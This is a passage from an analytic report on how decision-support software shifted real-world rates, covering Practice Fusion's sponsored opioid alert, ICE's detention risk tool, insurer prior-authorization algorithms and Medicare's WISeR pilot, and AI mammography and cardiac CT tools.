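If a medical board had reviewed the file of one of those additional patients, it would have found a complaint of pain, recorded scores, perhaps a completed questionnaire, a follow-up plan and a doctor's prescription for a legal drug. The alerts would have made the file look more thorough than usual. A strict reviewer might have criticised the doctor for starting a new patient on an extended-release opioid against the guideline. But that would have been a finding about one doctor, and the file did not record who had paid for the menu.

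Someone who tracked prescribing across all users of the software might have noticed a change. Practice Fusion did track it, and reported the results to the company that had paid for the alert. But a rising rate could not have shown why it was rising. Internal emails, the spreadsheet, the sales presentations and the contract proved the motive. In May 2016, for example, an employee reported that Purdue's staff kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main objective.

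Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. A little over $26 million of this was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the opioid alert. The rest settled civil claims, some of which concerned false statements about what the software could do, so the total does not measure the harm done by one alert. The civil claims also covered thirteen other arrangements in which drug companies allegedly paid for alerts meant to raise their sales. No court has ruled on those allegations. If they are true, the company regularly took money to shift prescribing.

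The deal also required Practice Fusion to make documents about the scheme public, and more than 400 are now online. An independent body must approve any sponsored alert before the company can use it. This is the right time for a review, because reviewers can examine the menu and its funding before millions of patients are affected.

Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring to pay kickbacks to Practice Fusion and to two other felonies. Its chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales. In April 2026, a judge ordered criminal penalties of more than $5 billion for all three crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. Mulvihill (2026) reported in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* that the sentence cleared the way for a company devoted to the public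 good to replace Purdue.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the government wants to deport. The law requires it to detain some of them, but an officer can choose to detain or release many others while their cases proceed. Since 2012 a program called the Risk Classification Assessment has advised officers on that choice. It uses information such as criminal history to rate a person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. According to The Intercept, it could originally recommend detention without bond, detention with the option of bond (a sum paid to secure release), outright release, or referral to a supervisor. Officers and their supervisors can override its recommendations.

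Evans and Koulish obtained the tool's rules through a lawsuit and made them public for the first time in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). The government had meant the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who posed a real risk, but over time the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer kinds of people.

The tool eventually stopped making two of its four recommendations. David Hausman, a legal scholar, analysed the agency's data for a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020). He found that the tool stopped recommending bond in about February 2015, under President Obama, and release in about June 2017, under President Trump. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, confirmed the second change a year later. In a statement reported by Defense One (2018), it said the aim was to "better align" ICE's processes with the president's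 executive order on border security, which is a policy reason rather than evidence that the tool had been predicting risk badly.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the change using a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions made just before and just after a date. The people ICE arrested in late May 2017 were probably much like those it arrested in mid-June, so a sudden drop in the release rate on June 5, the day the software changed, would most likely be due to that change. The weakness of this design is that it also captures the effect of anything else that changed on the same day.

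Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%, which means about 5,000 more people in detention for every 100,000 decisions. The new version of the tool also referred cases to supervisors only about a third as often as the old one, and its rate of recommending detention rose above 90%. Ratings of flight risk changed as well, and Hausman could not separate their effect from that of the missing recommendation, so the fall in releases is the effect of all the changes together. In a later court filing, summarised in the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, lawyers for detainees said that the 2017 version classed longstanding residents as high risks.

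### Overrides in one direction

Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. This is why deleting the release recommendation mattered so much, even though officers usually rejected it.

If the old tool recommended release for 100 people and officers overrode 60 of those recommendations, they released 40 people. If the new version recommends detention for the same 100 people, and officers override detention recommendations as rarely as before, they release perhaps one. Nobody's risk has changed, and officers can still release anyone they could before. The actual release rate fell by less than in this example, partly because officers also released people whom the old tool had not recommended for release.

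Hausman found that officers became only slightly more likely to override the tool, even though it was now recommending detention for people it would have recommended releasing a week earlier. Their supervisors became more likely to overrule release decisions, which offset some of the officers' added resistance and pushed the detention rate up further.

Judges have overridden advice to detain far more often than ICE officers have. In one study of criminal courts that Hausman cites, judges overrode more than half of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. He knows of no court where judges followed advice to detain almost every time, and he suggests that ICE officers may do so because they lack independence. An officer answers to a supervisor, who answers to the management that changed the tool. His result therefore applies more to advice within a chain of command than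 to advice given to doctors or judges. But it is consistent with Albright's finding in Kentucky that changing a recommendation can substantially change decisions.

### Detention rates as evidence in court

The New York Civil Liberties Union requested ICE's records in July 2018 and sued for them that December, after months with almost no response. The data led to a class action in February 2020 over detention in the New York City area. According to the complaint, as reported in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, ICE's release rate for people the government itself rated as low risk fell from about 47% between 2013 and June 2017 to 3% from then until September 2019.

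The Intercept gives the corresponding detention figures, 53% and 97%, but describes them as the tool's recommendations, while the complaint refers to decisions. The distinction makes little difference for the later period, because the New York office departed from the tool less than 1% of the time. Before 2017, officers often detained people against the tool's advice, so the rates of recommended and actual detention could have differed widely.

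ICE's main defence was that it had no policy against release and that its officers were using their discretion in each case. This would have been hard to refute from individual files, since an officer can lawfully detain any one of these people after considering the case. The sharp rise in New York's detention rate from 2017 persuaded Judge Alvin Hellerstein that the detainees were likely to be able to prove the policy existed. The government had acknowledged that a no-release policy would break immigration law, at least unless the agency first went through formal rule-making, with public notice and a chance to comment. In March 2020 the judge ordered the New York office to treat people no more strictly than it had before June 2017.

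The two sides settled in 2022, and ICE agreed to consider release case by case. When Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that the office was violating the settlement, he again relied on rates, which Newsday reported:

| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | about 16% | about 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

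New York's release rate fell from about 29% to about 2%, a much steeper drop than the halving Hausman found. The two are not comparable, because the New York figures average over several years and include the effects of every change in orders, staff and attitudes during that time. A change in the mix of cases could also have moved the rate, but according to the lawsuit, ICE had begun arresting more people without criminal convictions, which should have made releases more common.

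The last row of the table shows that a remedy may not restore the earlier rate. In the hospital that made platelet counts a default, orders returned to their old level as soon as staff reversed the setting. In New York, an injunction and a settlement did not bring releases back, so by then the rate depended on more than the tool's recommendation. The 2025 order requires ICE to draw up a compliance plan and extends outside monitoring by a day for each day the agency fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026.

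ICE was still using the tool in June 2024, when the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security published a review of it. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that officers had not completed the assessment for 33% of detained people, and that ICE had released 3% of the people the tool recommended detaining. The inspector general was mainly concerned that officers might release dangerous people. He described preventing such releases as the purpose of the process, although the government had introduced the tool to reduce detention. He also found that ICE had no formal policy on how officers should use the tool. HSToday reports that, in response, ICE planned to issue guidance by the end of November 2024.

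### How the two cases compare

Practice Fusion had no legitimate authority over how the country's doctors treat pain. It secretly sold influence over them, and its client profited. ICE does have authority over detention, within the limits of the law, and an elected president had called for stricter enforcement. Hausman treats the software change as a policy decision carried out through the tool, and suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change. A published rule would have given people a chance to object before ICE applied it to them.

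Practice Fusion added a treatment to a menu to raise a prescribing rate, and ICE deleted a recommendation and lowered a release rate. Doctors could still prescribe something else and officers could still release people, so each organisation could say that a person had made the decision.

The Practice Fusion case is better evidence than the ICE case that a company will pay to try to move a rate, because the emails show month by month what the two companies wanted. But nobody has published a credible estimate of how many prescriptions the alert caused. The ICE case is the better evidence that changing a tool can move a rate a long way, because there is a good estimate of the effect, though the agency's stated reason for the change amounts to a sentence in a press statement.

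Each organisation also held the records that outsiders would have needed to detect the shift, and the provider of a general AI adviser would hold the equivalent records. The patients did not know that an opioid company had helped to write the menu. ICE gave detainees a basic form stating only that it had decided to detain them, and did not tell them how the tool had rated them.

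## Do algorithms used by health insurers raise the rate of denial?

They probably do in some cases, but no public evidence shows by how much. At UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest American insurers, the denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled while the company was automating its reviews. In six states, use of certain treatments fell after Medicare hired technology companies to review requests for them. In both cases, other things changed at the same time as the software.

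### Where software enters prior authorization

Prior authorization is an insurer's requirement that it approve a service before paying for it. A doctor sends a request through a website or by fax, and the insurer's staff decide whether the treatment is medically necessary. If they refuse, patients can pay for the treatment themselves, and those who can't afford it go without.

Most of the public evidence comes from Medicare, which older Americans can receive in two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, usually without requiring them to get approval first (prior authorization). In Medicare Advantage, which now covers more than half of beneficiaries, the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum per member, so the insurer keeps more if it pays for less care. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery*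 (2024), these insurers received more than 46 million prior authorization requests in 2022 and denied 7.4% of them, fully or in part. Patients appealed fewer than one denial in ten. In the late 1980s, when prior authorization was starting to spread, insurers denied an estimated 1% to 2% of requests.

UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those it set aside for staff. In April 2021 a company committee approved another tool, which had shortened the average review by six to ten minutes in tests. A doctor or nurse still had to verify the main evidence. naviHealth, which has the same parent company as UnitedHealthcare, manages care after hospital stays for several insurers and uses an algorithm called nH Predict. In a sample case from a 2022 presentation about naviHealth, a care coordinator used nH Predict to work out the best place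 for a hospital patient to recover. Journalists reported in 2023 that naviHealth was using AI to set how long patients could stay in such places.

The insurers told the subcommittee that their software may only approve requests and that physicians make every final denial on medical grounds. Software can still raise the denial rate under this rule. Suppose staff review 1,000 requests and deny 100. The insurer then introduces software that approves the 600 requests that look easiest, including 10 that staff would have denied. Staff review the other 400. If they judged these as before, they would deny 90, and the overall denial rate would fall to 9%. But they know that the software did not approve these requests, and they have more time to look for objections, so they deny 120. The overall rate therefore rises from 10% to 12%.

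### Rising denials at UnitedHealthcare

The subcommittee focused on post-acute care, which patients receive in a facility after leaving the hospital. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intensive therapy, and long-term care hospitals treat people who remain critically ill. An insurer can save a lot by sending patients home instead. In 2022, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, while 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907.

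UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. Only the overall rate was public. If post-acute care made up 2% of all requests, a 14-percentage-point rise in its denial rate would add less than 0.3 points to the overall rate.

The best evidence that software contributed to the rise comes from the company's own test of the sorting model in early 2021. Minutes of a committee meeting record "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the increase came from "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review", so the company was apparently comparing the new decisions with earlier reviews. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

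This evidence is more direct than a coincidence of dates, but the subcommittee gives no figure for the increase. The company's explanation may also be right. If reviewers had overlooked a good reason to deny a request, denying it would have corrected an error. But in a borderline case, a reviewer who looks longer will often find something in the file that supports a denial, even though another reviewer might have approved the request.

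Denials for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022, and the subcommittee found that the increase accelerated after naviHealth began managing this care. At the end of 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct doubtful denials early. It could also use them to deny requests where an appeal was unlikely, which would raise the denial rate with few reversals. The discussion doesn't show that UnitedHealthcare did either.

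CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that CVS thought it should deny. In testing, these "mistake" approvals, as CVS called them, were ten times as common for post-acute care as for admissions to acute hospitals. An insurer has a financial reason to set a strict cut-off, because wrong approvals cost it money, while patients are the ones who go without care after a wrong denial.

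### Why timing does not show cause

UnitedHealthcare changed several things between 2019 and 2022, including the company that managed much of its post-acute care. The pandemic also changed which patients needed this care and where hospitals could send them. From March 2020 to May 2023, Medicare relaxed some admission rules so that crowded hospitals could move patients out, and some private insurers suspended prior authorization in parts of the country. The subcommittee found no sign that Medicare Advantage members needed less post-acute care than before. But the mix of patients in the requests could have changed, for instance if hospitals had started requesting post-acute care for patients who were less ill.

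The other two insurers in the investigation don't show a simple link between software and denial rates either. In April 2021 CVS deployed an AI program to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities, yet its denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable. Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which it reminded reviewers how expensive these hospitals were and taught them how to explain denials. Investigators could not establish how far Humana used automation, although it had been a client of naviHealth since 2017. Humana's case suggests that an insurer may be able to raise its denial rate just by instructing its staff.

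CVS's denial rate was stable, but the number of post-acute requests it subjected to prior authorization grew by 57.5% while its membership grew by only about 40%. It therefore reviewed about 12% more requests per member, and at an unchanged denial rate it would also have issued about 12% more denials per member. CVS had developed a program that suggested focusing on requests with "a significant probability to be denied". Software that helps an insurer choose which requests to review can thus increase the number of people refused care without changing the share of requests denied.

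The subcommittee's majority staff wrote *Refusal of Recovery* to expose insurers' conduct and chose their examples from more than 280,000 pages. They called the data troubling whether the denials came from predictive technology or human discretion. That is reasonable for a committee worried about access to care, but it does not show how many denials the software caused.

### High denial rates and successful appeals

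The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published two reports in June 2026 on the same kinds of care, covering 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. The table combines figures from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) with others reported by the research group KFF and the trade publication Healthcare Dive.

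| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | about a third | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | about a third | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41%, according to a 2026 letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The gap was wider for long-term care hospitals, where CVS denied 80% of requests, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% for the other 16 insurers, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The inspector general could not explain the differences, but suggested that some insurers might be interpreting the coverage criteria in their own way.

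The 99.7% reversal rate often cited in coverage of these reports is for appealed nursing-facility denials at UnitedHealthcare only. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealthcare largely drove the 95% average across insurers, because it received 42% of the appeals. But the other insurers must still have reversed about 92% of theirs for the average to reach 95%, so high reversal rates were not confined to one company.

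Reversals this frequent make it unlikely that the denials were borderline. If competent reviewers would disagree about these requests, a second reviewer should have upheld many of the denials. The first reviewers may have made clear mistakes, the doctors who appealed may have sent better documents, or insurers may have approved requests from anyone who persisted. The reversal rates for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, 43% and 36%, seem more consistent with borderline cases, although the rate for rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

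Appeals have little effect on the overall denial rate when few people make them, even if nearly all of them succeed. Of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility, the insurers denied about 120. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of these denials and won about 21 times. This left about 99 requests denied, so appeals lowered the denial rate only from 12% to about 10%. Nobody knows how many of the other 98 denials would have been reversed on appeal, because people with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal.

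naviHealth handled half of all nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of them, as HHS OIG found. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97%. This is consistent with the suspicion that naviHealth's methods raise denials, but the rates are not adjusted for differences between patients. Nor did the inspector general compare reviewers who saw a prediction from nH Predict with reviewers who didn't.

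The steep rise at UnitedHealthcare had also levelled off by then, at least for nursing facilities. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations puts the company's denial rate for these facilities at 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. The senators calculate that an increase of this size would mean thousands more denials a year, but a 0.3-point difference between a whole year and a single month could easily be seasonal.

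### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In 2023 less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient care and supplies was for services that needed prior authorization, according to Ohio State University College of Medicine's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington now need prior authorization for services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, or of little value to patients. These include epidural steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Six private companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

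The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) contrasts this with the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims, which are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, takes away a company's payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and reduces its pay for poor quality scores.

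These safeguards may be weaker than they sound. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained a CMS guide under which low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A company that received a fee for every denial and nothing for an approval would lose about 17% of its fees if patients appealed 18% of its denials and won 95% of those appeals, as they did with nursing facilities. A further 10% cut for poor quality would leave it with about 75% of the full amount, so it would still earn more by denying a doubtful request than by approving it. Doctors in traditional Medicare have the opposite incentive, because Medicare pays them for each procedure they perform.

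EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for information about the pilot and published about 1,000 pages of records in September. In the pilot's first three months, two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington, denied more requests than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected that many of the procedures were unnecessary, so a high denial rate is less alarming here than it would be for medical care in general. The records don't show how many of the denials were wrong.

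*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more pages in October, including letters from CMS to four of the six companies. Hanson reports that CMS told Virtix on March 17 that it had received several complaints from providers. Some decision letters had been blank or unfinished, and CMS also saw "denial patterns that raise questions" about the company's compliance with the program's guidance. However, the law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that CMS's corrective action against Virtix concerned late decisions, not the accuracy of the company's AI.

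The other letters dealt mostly with delays. Genzeon, the New Jersey company, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. Zyter in Arizona had not sent any decision letters by late February. It said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients describe a trial full of red tape.

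Congress may end the pilot long before its planned finish in December 2031. In June 2026 a House committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal funding for it, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. According to Hanson, the pilot is running under a stopgap spending law that expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try to end its funding in the next spending bill.

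### What happened to the use of treatments

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a collection of electronic health records for more than 300 million patients. They compared how often traditional Medicare patients received the targeted services each month in the six pilot states with how often they did in all other states and the District of Columbia, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*. The data cover the two years before the launch and the first six months after it.

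The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change where a program was not introduced from the change where it was. The table shows the study's own estimates next to the unadjusted changes that the physician Levin-Scherz (2026) gives in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change elsewhere | Estimated effect |
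|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −15% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | nearly −20% |
| Planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% | not significant |

For the injections, most of the effect comes from growth elsewhere that did not occur in the pilot states. A hospital manager in Ohio or Texas who looked only at local figures would have seen a modest fall and might have considered it unimportant.

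The services in the last row serve as a check because CMS had planned to include them in the pilot but never did. If doctors in the pilot states had been turning away from low-value procedures for some other reason, use of these services should have fallen too. It did not change significantly, which supports the researchers' view that the pilot caused the fall in the others.

The check isn't perfect, because the unadjusted figures show use of these services falling by about 7% relative to other states. The same calculation gives falls of 18% for injections and 19% for the other targeted services. If the 7% reflects a real difference between the states, it would be fair to subtract it from both results, leaving falls of about 13%. The pilot's effect would still be substantial, though this is a rough calculation from state averages.

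The effect also shrank quickly. Use of injections was about 21% lower than expected in the first quarter of 2026, but only about 9% lower in the second. For the other targeted services, the gap narrowed from 21% to 18%. The University of Minnesota suggests that the companies may have sorted out early problems, or that doctors may have learned how to meet the requirements. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett wonders whether the extra work is worthwhile if it makes "relatively little change in who gets care".

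Delay could explain much of the first-quarter fall. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals published by Senator Cantwell's office, procedures that used to take two weeks to complete were taking four to eight. If the pilot added three weeks to every patient's wait from January 1, three weeks' worth of procedures would move out of the thirteen-week first quarter. The total for that quarter would fall by 23%, even if every patient eventually got the treatment, and the second-quarter total would return to normal. The second-quarter falls of 9% and 18% are therefore a better guide to how much care patients went without, unless waits were still getting longer. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the patients had needed that care.

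### The effect of approval and the effect of AI

Medicare introduced three changes at once. Doctors had to ask permission, companies reviewed the requests with the help of AI, and those companies earned money from denials. Doctors in the study's comparison states generally faced none of this for the same services, so the estimates of 15% and nearly 20% are effects of the whole program. The AI could account for nearly all of these effects or none of them. It could even have made them smaller, if human reviewers working alone would have been slower or stricter.

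Requiring approval can reduce use even without software. A doctor may decide that an injection isn't worth the paperwork, or a patient may give up during a long wait. Neither is recorded as a denial, so the study does not show how much of the fall in treatment came from denials.

Some early figures from Texas suggest that human reviewers did not simply accept the software's recommendations. According to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's summary of a Washington Post analysis, companies approved 62% of WISeR requests at first and 84% after human review. If the first figure reflects the software's advice, reviewers reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals. The analysis contrasts the 84% with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, but that rate covers many kinds of care, while WISeR covers only services that CMS regards with suspicion. It is also unclear how many of the remaining 16%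 of requests the reviewers would have refused without seeing the software's answer.

Ohio may offer a way to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of having to ask permission. According to records that EFF obtained, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. If it did, Ohio's doctors had to ask permission for a time while no algorithm influenced the answer. A fall in treatment during that time would be due to the paperwork and delays. The comparison would be imperfect, because Innovaccer's website also opened late and doctors complained of long waits for a reply. A better test would randomly assign requests in the same state to clinicians who see the software's recommendation and clinicians who don't.

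## Do diagnostic and triage tools make clinicians test, treat and escalate more?

Some diagnostic and triage tools lead clinicians to do more, and others lead them to do less. American clinics that installed early mammography software recalled and biopsied more women. English hospitals that got software for analysing heart scans carried out fewer invasive tests. Newer mammography software has raised recall rates in some countries and lowered them in others.

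### Early mammography software

In breast screening, radiologists examine mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who have no symptoms. They recall women with suspicious findings for further tests, and some then have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample to check for cancer. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram in case the radiologist had overlooked them.

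Seven of 43 mammography centres in three American states installed computer-aided detection software between 1998 and 2002. After installation, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and their biopsy rate from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, but they found almost the same number of cancers (4.15 per 1,000 before and 4.20 after). The 36 centres that never installed the software recalled 11.2% of women, more than the seven had recalled before installation but less than they recalled after it. The patients and radiologists at the seven centres stayed much the same, so a change in case mix is unlikely to explain the increases.

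The software placed up to four marks on an average mammogram, and it produced nearly 2,000 false marks for every one that pointed to a cancer. Radiologists must have dismissed almost all of the false marks, but the few they acted on raised the recall rate by almost a third.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports an earlier, more promising test, in which 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms with and without such software. Of these sets, 31 were from women whose cancer was found only after a radiologist had cleared them. The radiologists picked out the cancer in 42.1% of readings of those 31 sets with the software and 32.2% without it. All 19 also recalled more women when they used the software. The share of readings of cancer-free sets that ended in a recall rose from 16.9% to 23.9%, which meant about two extra false recalls for each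 extra cancer detected.

But a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening. At the screening rate, the same changes in the radiologists' decisions would produce about 140 false recalls for each extra cancer found. The researchers who studied the seven centres estimated from their own data that there were 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer found.

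The increase at those seven centres was probably unusually large. A later study covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used the software. According to NEJM Clinician, the recall rate at the centres that adopted the software rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%. Once again, radiologists were no better at catching cancers with the software.

### Newer mammography software

Developers train the newer software on large collections of mammograms, and it can score a whole examination for risk. Most European screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, so they can use the score to decide how many readers each one needs.

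The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software sent most examinations to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it highlighted suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,110 recalls among 53,043 women with AI and 1,027 among 52,872 without. The recall rate was 8% higher with AI, which could be chance. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, so there was about one extra recall for each extra cancer, compared with 157 for the early American software.

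The final results support this. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of cancer-free women in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it, but this difference too could be due to chance.

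In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied about 462,000 women at 12 sites in Germany, where radiologists chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI. The software labelled low-risk examinations "normal" and showed an alert if a radiologist cleared an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Before adjustment, radiologists recalled 44.5 of every 1,000 women when they used AI and 38.4 when they did not. After the researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read the images and how the software had rated them, the rates were 37.4 with AI and 38.3 without.

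The adjustment reverses the result. The software had labelled more of the AI group's examinations "normal", so a difference in case difficulty doesn't explain the group's high raw recall rate. More probably, radiologists who recall many women used the AI viewer more often than their colleagues did. A hospital that compared only the raw rates would have attributed the extra recalls to the software instead of to its radiologists' habits.

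In Germany, AI had no apparent effect on the recall rate, but radiologists found more cancers with it. After adjustment, they found 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Biopsies rose from 9.6 to 10.4 per 1,000, although the range of uncertainty just includes no change.

In a Spanish study, software cleared low-risk examinations without any radiologist reading them. According to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr (2026), radiologists had 63.6% less work and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but the recall rate rose by 14.8%. Detection and recall both increased with ordinary two-dimensional mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional image.

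*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, by contrast, recalls fell by about 20.5% with AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings.

| Country and software | Change in recall rate | Cancers per 1,000 without software | Cancers per 1,000 with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early software (seven centres) | +31% | 4.15 | 4.20 |
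| Sweden | +8% | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Germany (adjusted) | −2.5% | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Spain | +14.8% | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Denmark | −20.5% | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The four European programs found between 1.0 and 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but recall rates rose in some and fell in others. These figures don't show whether all the extra diagnoses help the women. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled similar studies and found little overall change in recall (ratio 0.95). That average is of little use to a single hospital, whose own rate might rise or fall by far more than 5%.

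A much larger trial has begun recruiting in England and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### From an alert to a biopsy

The German study recorded what happened after radiologists using the AI viewer cleared an examination and the software objected:

| Step | Women | Per 1,000 women screened with AI |
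|---|---|---|
| The software showed an alert | 2,233 | 8.6 |
| The radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 4.1 |
| Radiologists recalled the woman | 541 | 2.1 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 0.8 |

Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts. When they accepted one, several radiologists still had to meet and confirm the suspicion before recalling the woman. About half of the accepted alerts led to a recall.

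Suppose the developer lowered the cut-off enough to double the number of alerts, from 0.9% of women to 1.7%, and radiologists treated the new alerts like the old ones. They would recall another 541 women on top of the 11,603 they actually recalled in the AI group, raising the recall rate by about 5%. A change that affects fewer than one woman in a hundred can have this effect because recalls are uncommon.

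About a quarter of the recalled women in the study had a biopsy. If that held for the additional 541, there would be about 135 more biopsies, an increase of about 5%. The additional recalls would lead to a cancer diagnosis less often than the existing ones, because the new alerts would be for examinations that the software scored as less suspicious. Radiologists might also reject more alerts because of alert fatigue, which would make the increase smaller.

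Repeated screening adds to the effect. With a 10.1% chance of recall each time, a woman who attends ten screenings has about a 66% chance of at least one recall. At 13.2%, the rate after the seven American centres installed the early software, her chance is about 76%. This assumes that the screenings are independent, which is not quite true, since some women's breasts are harder to examine.

### Blood flow in the heart

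English hospitals give many patients with chest pain a CT scan of the heart's arteries. The scan shows where an artery is narrow, but it is worse at showing whether the narrowing restricts blood flow enough to cause the pain. Doctors may therefore order further tests, including invasive angiography, which involves passing a thin tube into the arteries. Software from the company HeartFlow uses the original scan to model the arteries and estimate the flow through them, so the analysis does not require another visit.

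England's health service funded the software centrally, and hospitals began using it at different times. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* (Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues, 2025) covered 27 hospitals and compared 35,688 patients who had a scan before the software reached their hospital with 54,865 who had one afterwards.

| Within two years of the scan | Before | After |
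|---|---|---|
| Invasive angiography | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Invasive angiography that led to no stent or bypass | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Stent or bypass | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Other heart tests per 1,000 patients | 189 | 167 |

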